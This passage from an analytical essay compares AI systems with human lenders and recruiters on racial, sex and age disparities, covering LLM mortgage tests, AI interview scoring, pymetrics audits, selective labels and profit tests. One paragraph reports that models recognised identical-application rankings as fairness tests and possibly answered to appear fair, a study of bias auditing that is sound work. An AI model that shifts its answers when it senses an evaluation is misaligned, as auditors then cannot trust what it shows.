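*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known early test, run at Lehigh University in April 2024. The researchers took 1,000 real mortgage applications and wrote six versions of each, covering every combination of two races and three credit scores. They stated the applicant's race explicitly and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what rate. It was 8.5 percentage points less likely to approve Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. Raising the credit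 score by 61 points increased the chance of approval by 4.3 percentage points, so the racial gap in approvals was as large as the effect of about 120 credit-score points (8.5/4.3 × 61).

Gaps also appeared when only names or cities hinted at race. They varied considerably between models. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports that a 2023 version of GPT-4 showed virtually no bias in approvals. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated its approval gap and cut its interest rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points.

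Bowen and colleagues also had a human baseline, a separate set of loans that real lenders had approved. The lenders charged Black and white borrowers with similar credit risk the same rates, and the two groups were about equally likely to fall behind on payments. The model's rates also showed no gap when it wasn't given the borrowers' race. When it was given race, which underwriting software isn't allowed to use, it charged Black borrowers more and so treated the two groups less equally on price than the lenders had.

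Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave open models from July 2024 one-line loan requests from a "Black" or "white" man and found larger racial gaps than in historical lending data. The historical data cover different applicants and loans, so this is weak evidence that the models were more biased than loan officers.

Newer models give different results. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models in autumn 2026 to rate applications for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. The finances were identical, and the prompt stated the applicant's race, sex, age, citizenship and education. On average, Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants, and women scored 0.53 points higher than men. There were exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which rated Black applicants lower. Having a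 degree raised scores by 1.54 points, a larger difference than that for race or sex. In a real applicant pool where a smaller share of Black applicants have degrees, this would offset part of their advantage.

Differences of a point or so matter only for applicants close to a lender's cut-off, and Chupilkin's models had no cut-off. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five recent models for yes-or-no decisions as well as ratings and rankings, and signalled race and sex only through names. None of their 36 comparisons across lending, hiring and medical triage was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In lending, applicants with Black names got ratings 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale. The rankings were less precise and couldn't rule out a small penalty for minority loan applicants.

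Their audit also had the models rank four applications that were identical except for the names, and the models always declared a tie. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. They did much the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties may have come from the identical text rather than from the models adjusting their answers to appear fair. Either way, an auditor learns almost nothing from the ties. Single applications were safer to use, because no model described them as tests without being asked.

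*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found that open models also approved mortgages at the same rate for Black and white names. However, the names still affected the models' internal representations, and artificially amplifying that effect could reverse decisions.

An audit of final decisions can also miss bias earlier in the process. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulated credit underwriting by teams of AI agents, and found small differences in approvals but a clear effect of educational prestige on the scores behind them. *MortarBench* (2026) tested whether models could spot transfers from abroad in an applicant's bank statement. The models classed transfers from people with English names as foreign 15.7 per cent of the time, and transfers from people with other names far more often, even when those names were in Latin script. An underwriter who later saw only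 a list of "foreign" deposits could not tell that names had produced it.

The studies by Chupilkin, Vohra and Ravikiran, and Tripathy and Buckmann all lack a human baseline, so we don't know whether loan officers would have done better with the same files. Researchers could make this comparison without much difficulty by giving a model the kind of files that Brock and De Haas gave to Turkish loan officers.

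### Discretion and unequal inputs

Automation reduces the discretion that lets staff favour one applicant over another. The PPP shows that this can matter a great deal when there is no risk to assess, but it would have mattered much less in mortgages. Bhutta and colleagues estimate that if lenders had followed the software's recommendation in every case, the gap in rejections between Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 points. Lenders would have rejected fewer people from every group, but existing inequality in credit scores, debts and savings would still have affected who was rejected.

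Fixed rules can magnify small differences in these inputs. García and Garriga (2026) analysed over 30 million applications in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* and found that the rejection rate jumps by 15 to 17 percentage points where debt payments reach half of income. Someone who earns $6,000 a month and owes $2,940 in monthly debt payments is just below that line, at 49 per cent. If the lender can't verify $150 of the income, the ratio rises above 50 per cent. The rule is the same for everyone, so a test for unequal treatment won't detect a problem, even if one group has more trouble documenting its income.

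Bhutta and colleagues therefore think that stricter enforcement of the ban on unequal treatment can do little more to close the gap, and that better credit data might help more. In 2018 and 2019, Fannie Mae's software did not consider whether applicants had paid their rent on time. It now does, so people who have rented for years but borrowed little can show that they pay what they owe.

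## Do hiring algorithms treat groups more equally than recruiters?

In the mortgage market, researchers could compare a lender's decision with the software's recommendation for the same applicant. Employers rarely have both decisions, because recruiters seldom read applications that an algorithm has rejected. A fair comparison requires the recruiter and the algorithm to assess the same applicants independently. Cowgill's experiment came close to this, but it randomised only candidates whom the algorithm had approved.

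### The same interviews, scored twice

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) probably provide the best comparison so far, in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. In 2024 they advertised real US jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators, and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to interview by recording video or audio answers to five standard questions, with no interviewer present. Four professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored 1,019 completed interviews, using the same criteria and 0-to-5 scale. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool used only transcripts. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 earlier interviews, each rated by two or three human experts.

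| | All candidates | Recruiters' top quarter | Tool's top quarter | Tool's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 52% | 58% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% | 42% |

The minority applicants in the table are mostly Black or Hispanic. Avery and colleagues grouped Asian applicants with white ones because neither group is scarce in technology jobs.

The share of women was nearly 15 percentage points higher in the tool's top quarter than in the recruiters' top quarter, and the share of minority applicants was 7 points higher. Comparing the top tenths is misleading, although it shows even larger differences, because the recruiters gave so many identical scores that their top tenth and top quarter had the same cut-off. That comparison is therefore between about 100 of the tool's candidates and about 250 of the recruiters'.

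A shortlist can have more women without being more equal. The shares in the table imply that the recruiters selected women at 0.84 times the rate of men, which passes the four-fifths rule. The tool selected men at 0.65 times the rate of women, which fails it. For minority applicants, the recruiters' ratio was 0.91, while the tool's was 0.80, with white and Asian applicants selected at the lower rate. An auditor who had only the impact ratios would conclude that the recruiters treated the groups more equally.

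Part of the tool's apparent preference for women may come from pooling applicants for three jobs. Women were 71 per cent of applicants for the content job and 21 per cent of those for programming, so a tool that gave content creators higher scores would seem to favour women. Men scored 0.19 points lower than women on average, but only 0.10 points lower when Avery and colleagues controlled for applicants' other characteristics.

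### Careers as a check

The tool's shortlist would still be fair if women had given better answers. Avery and colleagues had no independent measure of answer quality, but about a year later they found some 80 per cent of the applicants on LinkedIn and checked who had a new job or role. Candidates whom the tool had scored one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one. The figure for the recruiters' scores was 3.9 points, which fell to 0.9 when the researchers controlled for the tool's scores. Among applicants who had been unemployed, only the tool's scores predicted who found work.

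So the tool predicted better than the recruiters, though neither predicted well. Its scores account for 2 per cent of the variation in who found a new job or role, and the recruiters' scores account for 0.6 per cent. When both scores are in the same model, the difference between them is significant only at the 10 per cent level for this outcome.

Careers are also an imperfect standard, because other employers' recruiters decide who gets a new job. If those recruiters undervalue women, women will have worse careers than their ability warrants, and scores that mark women down will seem more accurate than they are. This can't easily explain why the tool predicted careers better, since it marked women up. But we still don't know whether it marked them up by the right amount. Men were roughly 5 percentage points more likely to find a new job than women with the same score from the tool, though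 this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. If the gap is real, either the tool overrates women or employers underrate them, and we can't tell which from the career data.

The study also can't separate the effect of using the tool from the effect of using transcripts, because the tool had transcripts and the recruiters had recordings. Recruiters could react to an accent, a face or a messy bedroom. If they had read the transcripts instead, their shortlists might have looked more like the tool's, and an employer could then get much of the benefit without buying software. The study also had only four recruiters, which is a small sample.

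### How the recruiters' scores went wrong

Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews in random order over 15 days, so candidates scored late in the day should have been no better or worse than the others. But scores were lowest in the late morning, rose around midday, levelled off in the afternoon and rose again in the evening. The later in the day a recruiter gave a score, the less it predicted about the candidate's career.

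Avery and colleagues also found signs of anchoring, where a first impression pulls later judgements towards it. The recruiters' scores for the first answer correlated above 0.8 with their scores for each of the other four, while the tool's correlations were between 0.49 and 0.56. As later answers were added, the tool's scores became steadily better at predicting new jobs, but the recruiters' hardly improved. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would any other trait that stays the same through all five answers and appears only in the recording, such as a confident voice.

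The third problem was rating compression, the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. Nearly half of the recruiters' scores lay between 3 and 4. If two candidates deserve 3.4 and 3.9 but a recruiter gives both 3.5, the employer has to choose between them on some other ground or at random. Because of compression, the recruiters' scores did not separate out a top tenth of candidates.

These habits help explain why the recruiters predicted careers poorly, but not why they scored men higher. Men and women were equally likely to be scored at a bad time of day. Anchoring could spread a prejudice, but only one that already exists. For example, a recruiter who reacts badly to a candidate's accent in the first answer may carry that reaction through the other four.

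A tool trained on human ratings can still outperform human raters, probably because hour-to-hour variation in the raters' judgement averages out over thousands of interviews, but a bias that most of them shared would not.

### Applicants who never finish the interview

These comparisons all exclude applicants who dropped out. Avery and colleagues asked a randomly chosen control group only to confirm that they were still interested, and 85 per cent did. Of the applicants invited to a recorded interview, 40 per cent completed it, compared with 68 per cent of a small group invited to a live interview on Zoom. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, but there was no such gap in the control group.

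Telling applicants that AI would score the recording lowered completion by only 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The recorded format seems to have put people off more than the AI scoring did. In a follow-up experiment with 606 people who had suitable skills, those who imagined a recorded interview thought that 35 per cent of applicants had been invited, while those who imagined a live one thought that 21 per cent had. The recorded-interview group also rated the process as less fair.

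An audit that starts with completed interviews will miss any difference in who completes them. If about 42 per cent of men and 37 per cent of women finish, women's completion rate is 0.88 times men's. Multiplying this by the recruiters' ratio of 0.84 gives about 0.74 for the two stages together, which fails the four-fifths rule even though each stage passes on its own. If the tool scored the interviews instead, women's combined rate would still be higher than men's.

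### Different algorithms and different shortlists

Another AI tool might have produced a different shortlist from the same interviews. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman simulated how several résumé-screening algorithms would have chosen among an employer's past applicants. The main result, as Avery and colleagues summarise it, is that the algorithms would have picked candidates who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters picked. But a conventional algorithm, which ranks people by their predicted chance of success, chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, while one that also favoured applicants whose chances were harder to predict chose a more diverse group than the recruiters.

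Suppose an employer has interviewed 100 graduates of well-known universities and made offers to 30, and has interviewed 10 graduates of a small college and made offers to 2. The estimated success rates are 30 and 20 per cent. A conventional algorithm will always prefer the first group, so the employer will never learn whether the 20 per cent was bad luck. An exploring algorithm adds a bonus that is larger when there is less evidence. If the bonus is two standard errors, the scores are

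0.30 + 2√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.39 for the well-known universities,

0.20 + 2√(0.20 × 0.80 / 10) = 0.45 for the small college.

The next interview therefore goes to the graduate of the small college. If such interviews keep going badly, the bonus shrinks and the algorithm goes back to selecting graduates of well-known universities. Groups that an employer has rarely interviewed benefit most, even if the algorithm has no information about race. As in Cowgill's experiment, though, a candidate counts as successful if the employer makes an offer, so neither algorithm can correct the interviewers' biases.

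Employers can also let managers overrule the algorithm. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. Exceptions based on good private information about candidates should have improved the results, so many were probably mistakes or favouritism. The study doesn't show whether overruling the test hurt one group more than another, and it doesn't cover reviewers who follow biased advice.

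### Fair on average, unfair by position

The pymetrics data come from actual use on a much larger scale, covering 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, but Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data to test (10.62 per cent).

That figure includes a correction for running many tests, which should keep false alarms to about 5 per cent of the flagged positions, or around four of the 82. Without the correction, the count is 136. The test compares each group with whichever group did best, and some group will always do best by luck. But luck isn't a good explanation for the result, because the same method flagged fewer than 1 per cent of positions for white or Hispanic applicants. The true number may be higher, because about 60 per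 cent of applicants had no recorded race and the researchers had to leave out positions with few known cases.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, explains the effect of pooling using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The gap can disappear in the pooled results even if the tool doesn't favour Black applicants for any job, as these invented figures show.

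| Recommended | Black applicants | White applicants | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 1.17 |

The tool treats the groups equally in the warehouse and very unequally in finance. When the two jobs are pooled, it appears to favour Black applicants, because most of them applied for the job that is easier to get. Pooling can also make equal treatment look like bias against Black applicants. If the tool recommended 80 per cent of each group for the warehouse and 40 per cent of each group for finance, but most Black applicants had applied to finance, the pooled ratio could fall below 0.8. In the real data, Black applicants' impact ratio was 0.94 in sales but 0.65 in architecture and engineering, though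 the second figure covers only eight positions.

US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official example for New York City's audit law appears to merge data from different positions and employers. A vendor could therefore follow the example and never find the 82 positions.

### What the pymetrics study can't compare

Pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before an employer uses it. Outside researchers funded by the company confirmed that it had constrained the seven models they inspected. Some models still showed adverse impact, and the reason is unclear. The real applicants may have differed from the people the company tested its models on.

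The training method may also contribute, because each model learns to tell the employer's chosen staff from random people. Suppose a bank has mostly hired confident risk-takers because its managers like them. Those employees will take more risks in the games than the random people do, so the model will favor risk-taking whether or not it helps anyone do the job. The bank can't use the cautious people it never hired to correct the model, because it doesn't know how they would have performed. If willingness to take risks in a game differs between racial groups, the managers' preference will produce a racial gap in scores. The employer's past choices are then the reference standard for every new applicant, even though no recruiter assesses the applicants.

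But none of this shows that pymetrics made hiring less equal. Stanford HAI says that such tools "increase racial bias", but the researchers had no recruiters' decisions on the same applicants to compare with. They also had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the job, and didn't know how employers used the recommendations. The data do show a serious gap in pymetrics's recommendations. If it had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

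Pymetrics could answer the question by sending recruiters a random sample of applications without its recommendations. A few hundred applications for each flagged position would be enough.

### A Turing test for recruiters

Employers increasingly screen applicants with general-purpose language models, which can judge a CV without training on the employer's records. Only a few studies compare these models with recruiters on the same candidates. *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, used choices that 277 recruiters in Ecuador made in 2020. The recruiters believed they were doing an ordinary consulting job. For each of ten vacancies, they chose between two candidates with roughly equal qualifications. In most pairs, the candidates differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether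 they came from Venezuela.

The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They defined the "machine" answer for each pair as the candidate whom the model chose most often when it had only basic instructions. They then gave every recruiter, human or artificial, a score for how machine-like his or her choices were. The probability that recruiter i agrees with the machine answer on pair j is

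1 / (1 + exp[−αⱼ(μᵢ − βⱼ)]),

where μ is the recruiter's score, β is the score at which agreement becomes as likely as disagreement, and α measures how sharply the pair separates machine-like recruiters from others. Test designers use the same formula to estimate students' ability from exams with questions of varying difficulty.

The model with basic instructions scored 1.77 standard deviations above the average recruiter. Telling it to impersonate individual recruiters, and showing it only the information each recruiter had opened, reduced the difference to 0.80. Simulated recruiters who chose at random came much closer, at 0.30 below the human average. Abril and colleagues best reproduced the spread of human scores with a mixture of 89 per cent random choosers and 11 per cent machines.

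The score measures only agreement with the model, so it can't show whether the recruiters' randomness was fair. The study suggests it may be a kind of fairness, because two equally good candidates should have equal chances. But suppose the model always picks the candidate with slightly more experience, and a recruiter always picks the Ecuadorian over the Venezuelan. If experience has nothing to do with nationality in these pairs, the two will agree about half the time, and the recruiter will look random while rejecting every Venezuelan. The study is good evidence that the model was more consistent than the recruiters, but it doesn't show which of them treated migrants, women or gay applicants more equally.

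### Four groups that don't exist

A language model can also develop a bias while it works. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, adapted a hiring game from psychology. The player fills 40 vacancies in an imaginary city, choosing each time among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. After each choice the player learns whether the hire succeeded. The player does not know that every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job.

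The researchers measured segregation with an index. For each group, it takes the shares p of the group's hires that went to each class of job and calculates

2 − (−Σ p log₂ p).

The bracketed term is the entropy of the group's jobs. It is 2 when the hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 when they are all in one class. The index is therefore 0 for an even spread, 1 for a group split equally between two classes, and 2 for a group confined to one. The final figure is the index averaged over groups and games.

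Human players scored 0.84 for segregation, and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39, about 65 per cent more. Random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, so chance alone makes the spread uneven. Subtracting 0.25 from both scores makes the models' nearly twice the human players'. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, close to complete segregation.

The models segregate because, like the conventional algorithm in *Hiring as Exploration*, they explore too little. After a Tufa doctor succeeds, a model keeps hiring Tufa doctors without finding out whether a Weki would do as well. The pairings of groups with jobs differed from game to game, so the models probably weren't repeating associations from their training data. Newer and larger models segregated more, and models that did better on a standard test of stereotypes also tended to segregate more. Making the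 models' answers more random reduced segregation only a little, while instructions that made diversity an explicit goal reduced it most.

The models arguably did what they were asked. They were told to maximise successful hires, and since everyone succeeds 90 per cent of the time, segregation doesn't reduce the expected number of successes. People had the same incentives but spread the jobs more evenly. A real employer that gave a model this goal would get a segregated workforce without anyone intending it.

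Many audits would miss this bias. If each group receives ten of the 40 jobs, the selection rates are equal and every impact ratio is 1, even if all the doctors are Tufa and all the janitors are Weki. Testing the model on single applications would also miss it, because the bias develops only after the model receives some results. Wu and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so their figures may not hold for current ones.

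### Audits of newer models

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) describes an audit more like a correspondence experiment, which tested ten open models of moderate size, all released in 2025 or later. Each model received a vacancy and two career profiles for the same occupation, and chose one person to call back. The researchers varied the name on one profile to signal race and sex, and its graduation date to signal age.

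The models tended to favour Black, female and younger applicants. Age had the largest effect. Depending on the model, signs that an applicant was over 45 rather than under 35 lowered the callback rate by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Employers in correspondence experiments also call back fewer older applicants, so the models' age bias runs in the same direction as people's, but their racial bias runs in the opposite direction.

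Bone and colleagues also compared each model with its base version, which had learned only to continue text. Post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, lowered the callback rate of older applicants by a further 3.6 points on average, with a drop in eight of the ten models. It also made the models give more weight to qualifications, which an employer would want.

Post-training made the models agree more, so more applicants were rejected by nearly all of them. The researchers counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. Independent fifty-fifty choices would exclude about 1 per cent of applicants (11/1,024). The base models excluded 5.6 per cent, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3 per cent. Much of the increase probably reflects agreement about who was better qualified. But the post-trained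 models excluded 20.1 per cent of older applicants and 14.5 per cent of younger ones, and qualifications can't explain that difference because the researchers tested the same profiles with both ages.

Rejections were similarly concentrated on the same people in the pymetrics data. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were rejected from all four. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 42 per cent, only about 3 per cent would have been rejected from all four. An employer auditing its own tool can't see this pattern, because it doesn't know what happened to its rejected applicants elsewhere.

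An algorithm can also give two groups the same average score while judging them by different standards. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found minimal average discrimination by a language model, but the model weighted evidence of productivity differently for different groups. Suppose a model gives every woman 65 points, and gives men 70 if they have a certificate and 60 if they don't. If half the men have one, both groups average 65. Yet men score higher than equally qualified women among candidates with the certificate, and lower among those without it. The researchers also explain how to run the same test on human recruiters.

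### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how studies ask models to decide. Bone and colleagues made models choose between two people, which can turn a tiny preference into a large gap. If a model rates two applicants at 7.1 and 7.0 out of 10 and always picks the higher, the first gets every callback. If it judged each applicant separately, with a pass mark of 6, it would accept both. Vohra and Ravikiran asked for separate decisions and found no significant differences in hiring.

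The results also depend on which models are tested. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* reports that post-training makes models much more sensitive to race. Across the ten models in *Monocultural Biases*, post-training had a small average effect on racial bias, and the effect nearly vanished when two models, from Google and IBM, were left out. Those two were biased against Black applicants before post-training and close to neutral afterwards. Both studies could be right about the models they tested. An employer therefore needs an audit of the version it uses, and a new one when the vendor updates it.

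The difference between matched and real applicants is larger, because a test that changes only a name misses everything else that differs between groups. The pymetrics models were given no names, but they selected Black applicants at lower rates in some positions because of how those applicants played the games. The transcripts in the study by Avery and colleagues also contained real differences between applicants, which happened to favour women and minority applicants. The career data couldn't settle whether those differences reflected merit.

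Recruiters also differ from one another, so whether an algorithm looks fair can depend on which employer it is compared with. An algorithm that gave white applicants a 2-point advantage would have halved the racial gap that Kline and colleagues found in their experiment at car dealers and roughly doubled the gap they found at engineering services firms.

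## Are repayment and job performance better references than human judgement?

If the verdict on an algorithm depends on whose decisions an auditor compares it with, the auditor could compare it with later outcomes instead, such as loan repayment or job performance. Outcomes can show that a decision-maker was wrong. For example, a loan officer might consider an applicant weak and approve the loan reluctantly. If the borrower then pays every instalment, the repayment record is evidence that the officer misjudged the applicant.

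US lending law gives auditors another reason to use repayment. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) that creditworthiness is the only justification courts have accepted for disparate impact in lending. Repayment records are direct evidence of creditworthiness, while loan officers' opinions are evidence of it only to the extent that they are accurate.

### Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid

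Outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision-maker accepted, which is known as the selective labels problem. In lending, most outcomes can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from the US platform LendingClub, which issued 53,367 loans in 2012 and rejected 337,277 applications, so repayment is unknown for 86 per cent of applicants. The two sets of files also record different things. For example, a rejected file shows the amount the applicant asked for, while an issued loan's file may show a smaller amount set by LendingClub's credit department.

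*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications. Of those 4,000 borrowers, 169 defaulted, or 4.2 per cent. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7 per cent, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 61 per cent, if none would have. The bank's records can't narrow that range without a further assumption.

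Many auditors leave out the rejected applicants. Suppose 60 people in group A and 60 in group B would repay a loan, and an auditor tests a new algorithm only on those whom loan officers accepted in the past.

| People who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 | 60 |
| Officers accepted | 50 | 30 |
| Algorithm approves, of those the officers accepted | 45 (90%) | 27 (90%) |
| Algorithm approves, of those the officers rejected | 8 of 10 | 6 of 30 |
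| Algorithm approves in total | 53 (88%) | 33 (55%) |

The algorithm has learned to turn away the same people from group B as the officers did, but the auditor sees only the third row and concludes that it treats good borrowers equally. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair credit algorithms are for everyone who applies. The error need not favour the algorithm, and the accepted members of a group can also look better than the group as a whole, as in the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe.

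Lenders often try to fill the gap by predicting whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) applies a similar idea to fairness, using a model to supply the missing labels. The simplest form of reject inference assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same file. That assumption fails if a loan officer rejected people because of something that isn't in the file. *The price of a weak shadow variable* tries a more sophisticated correction on the German bank's data and concludes that the data aren't enough to determine the bias it is meant to correct.

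For US mortgages, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found a better substitute in *How Costly is Noise?* Most rejected applicants still have a credit card or a car loan, so they checked whether each applicant, accepted or rejected, fell at least 90 days behind on another loan in the two years after applying. Among people who got a mortgage, default on other loans predicted mortgage default well. It is reasonable to guess that the same holds for people who didn't get one, though nobody can check.

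### Learning from lenient decision-makers

Another approach uses the fact that some decision-makers reject far fewer people than others. Suppose a bank assigns applications to its loan officers at random. Three officers approve 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the applicants from group B, and 6, 7 and 8 per cent of the borrowers they approve later default. Because assignment was random, the officers saw similar applicants, so the more lenient officers' higher default rates come from the extra people they approved. If the trend continues, an officer who approved everyone would see a default rate of 9 per cent. This estimate covers all applicants from group B, including those whom every real officer would reject.

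Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used this idea to audit an algorithm they had trained to recommend which defendants New York City should release before trial. The court finds out whether defendants would skip a hearing or get rearrested only if a judge releases them. The data covered 595,186 cases, which the courts had assigned to 268 judges more or less at random. No judge released everyone, so they extrapolated to a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who did.

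For each race, the method needs two numbers that the records don't directly contain. One is μ, the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. The other is ρ, the share whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. If R is the share whom the algorithm would release, its release rate is

ρ / μ among defendants who would commit misconduct, and

(R − ρ) / (1 − μ) among those who wouldn't.

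Arnold and colleagues estimated μ at 0.346 for white defendants and 0.436 for Black defendants, and ρ at 0.226 and 0.213. The algorithm would therefore release about 65 per cent of the white defendants who would commit misconduct and 49 per cent of the Black defendants who would. The racial gap was much smaller among defendants who would not commit misconduct. Averaged over both kinds of defendant, it was 7.9 percentage points, about three-quarters of the raw gap in release recommendations.

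Using only released defendants would have lowered the estimate by just 1.2 points. This is reassuring for auditors, but New York's judges released 73 per cent of defendants, and some released 85 per cent or more. The German bank accepted only 41 per cent of applicants and LendingClub 14 per cent, and an employer may hire one applicant in fifty. The further an auditor has to extrapolate, the more the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. In the example of the three loan officers, the straight line implies that 18 per cent of the last tenth of applicants would default. If the true figure were 40 per cent, the default rate for the whole group would be 11.2 per cent, not 9 per cent.

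The method also needs the assignment of cases to decision-makers to be as good as random. This is common in courts but less so in banks, where applicants often choose a branch or a broker. Decision-makers must also affect the outcome only by saying yes or no. If a lenient loan officer also offers cheaper loans, those loans are easier to repay, so the officer's default rate will look too low. Hiring probably breaks this condition more often than lending does, because the manager who hires someone often trains and supervises that person too. But the method doesn't require officers to agree about who is risky, so it works even if a lenient officer rejects some people whom a strict one would accept.

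*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), by the same researchers, suggests lending and hiring as further uses. It also reports that correcting for selective labels cut a bail algorithm's prediction error by about an eighth but hardly changed the racial gap in its scores. The gap came from the inputs, so better labels alone would not have fixed it. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction than white defendants who would behave the same way, and the algorithm treated the conviction as a sign of risk.

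### Why default rates mislead

Suppose a lender has complete and accurate repayment records for its borrowers. An auditor might use them to run an outcome test, which compares how accepted people from each group later perform. The idea is that a lender who holds group B to a higher standard than group A will accept only B's safest applicants, so B's borrowers will default less often than A's.

Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's risk of default perfectly and accepts anyone whose risk is below 10 per cent. In group A, half of the applicants have a 2 per cent risk and half have an 8 per cent risk. In group B, everyone has an 8 per cent risk. The lender accepts them all, and the default rates are 5 per cent in A and 8 per cent in B. The outcome test indicates that the lender was more lenient towards B, although the lender applied the same rule to everyone.

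Equal default rates can be just as misleading. Suppose group A is unchanged, but half of group B has a 5 per cent risk of default and the other half a 9 per cent risk. The lender now requires a risk below 6 per cent from group B only, so it accepts just the safer half. Borrowers from both groups default at 5 per cent, and the lender passes the test while turning away people it would have accepted had they belonged to A.

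Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. A lender's standard determines the risk of its marginal borrowers, the riskiest people it will accept. The average also includes borrowers well within that limit, and groups can differ in how many such borrowers they have. Similarly, an employer's hires from one group can perform better on average even if the employer held every group to the same standard.

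A profit test gets around this by looking at what the lender earned after charging for risk. Suppose the lender makes one-year loans, loses the whole amount if a borrower defaults, and wants to earn 8 per cent on every loan. For a borrower with a risk p, it has to charge an interest rate i such that

(1 − p)(1 + i) = 1.08.

This gives 10.2 per cent interest for borrowers with a 2 per cent risk and 17.4 per cent for those with an 8 per cent risk. In the first example, the lender then earns 8 per cent on both groups, even though B defaults more. If the lender has misjudged B and the true risk is 10 per cent, its return on B falls to 5.7 per cent, and those borrowers are paying too little for their risk. If B's true risk is 6 per cent, the return is 10.3 per cent and they are paying too much.

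### An audit of 79,251 loans

Coots and colleagues ran this test on a US online lending platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They had the repayment histories of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and all the inputs to the platform's risk model. For each group they calculated the internal rate of return, the annual rate at which the discounted repayments add up to the amount lent.

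The platform earned 7.7 per cent on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3 per cent on loans to men and 9.1 per cent on loans to women. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers therefore got better terms than the other three groups, and men got better terms than women.

The platform deliberately aims for higher returns from riskier borrowers, whereas the simple version of the test assumes that it is indifferent to risk. Lower returns from Black borrowers and men would therefore be no sign of bias if these groups were safer. But Coots and colleagues found that they were among the riskiest, and that the platform had set some of its highest return targets for them, so allowing for risk aversion makes the gaps in returns harder to explain. Shopping around didn't seem to be the reason either, because the gaps were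 similar in a simulation in which every approved applicant took the loan originally requested.

The most likely cause is miscalibration. The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, without race or gender. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's interest rates suggest the same problem. Among borrowers paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

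When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, the miscalibration disappeared, so its predictions were right on average for each group. The model hardly got any better at ranking borrowers. Its chance of rating a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who didn't rose from 66.5 to 66.7 per cent. Under this model, approval rates would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 3 points for Black applicants, and the average interest rate for Black borrowers would rise by 0.8 points.

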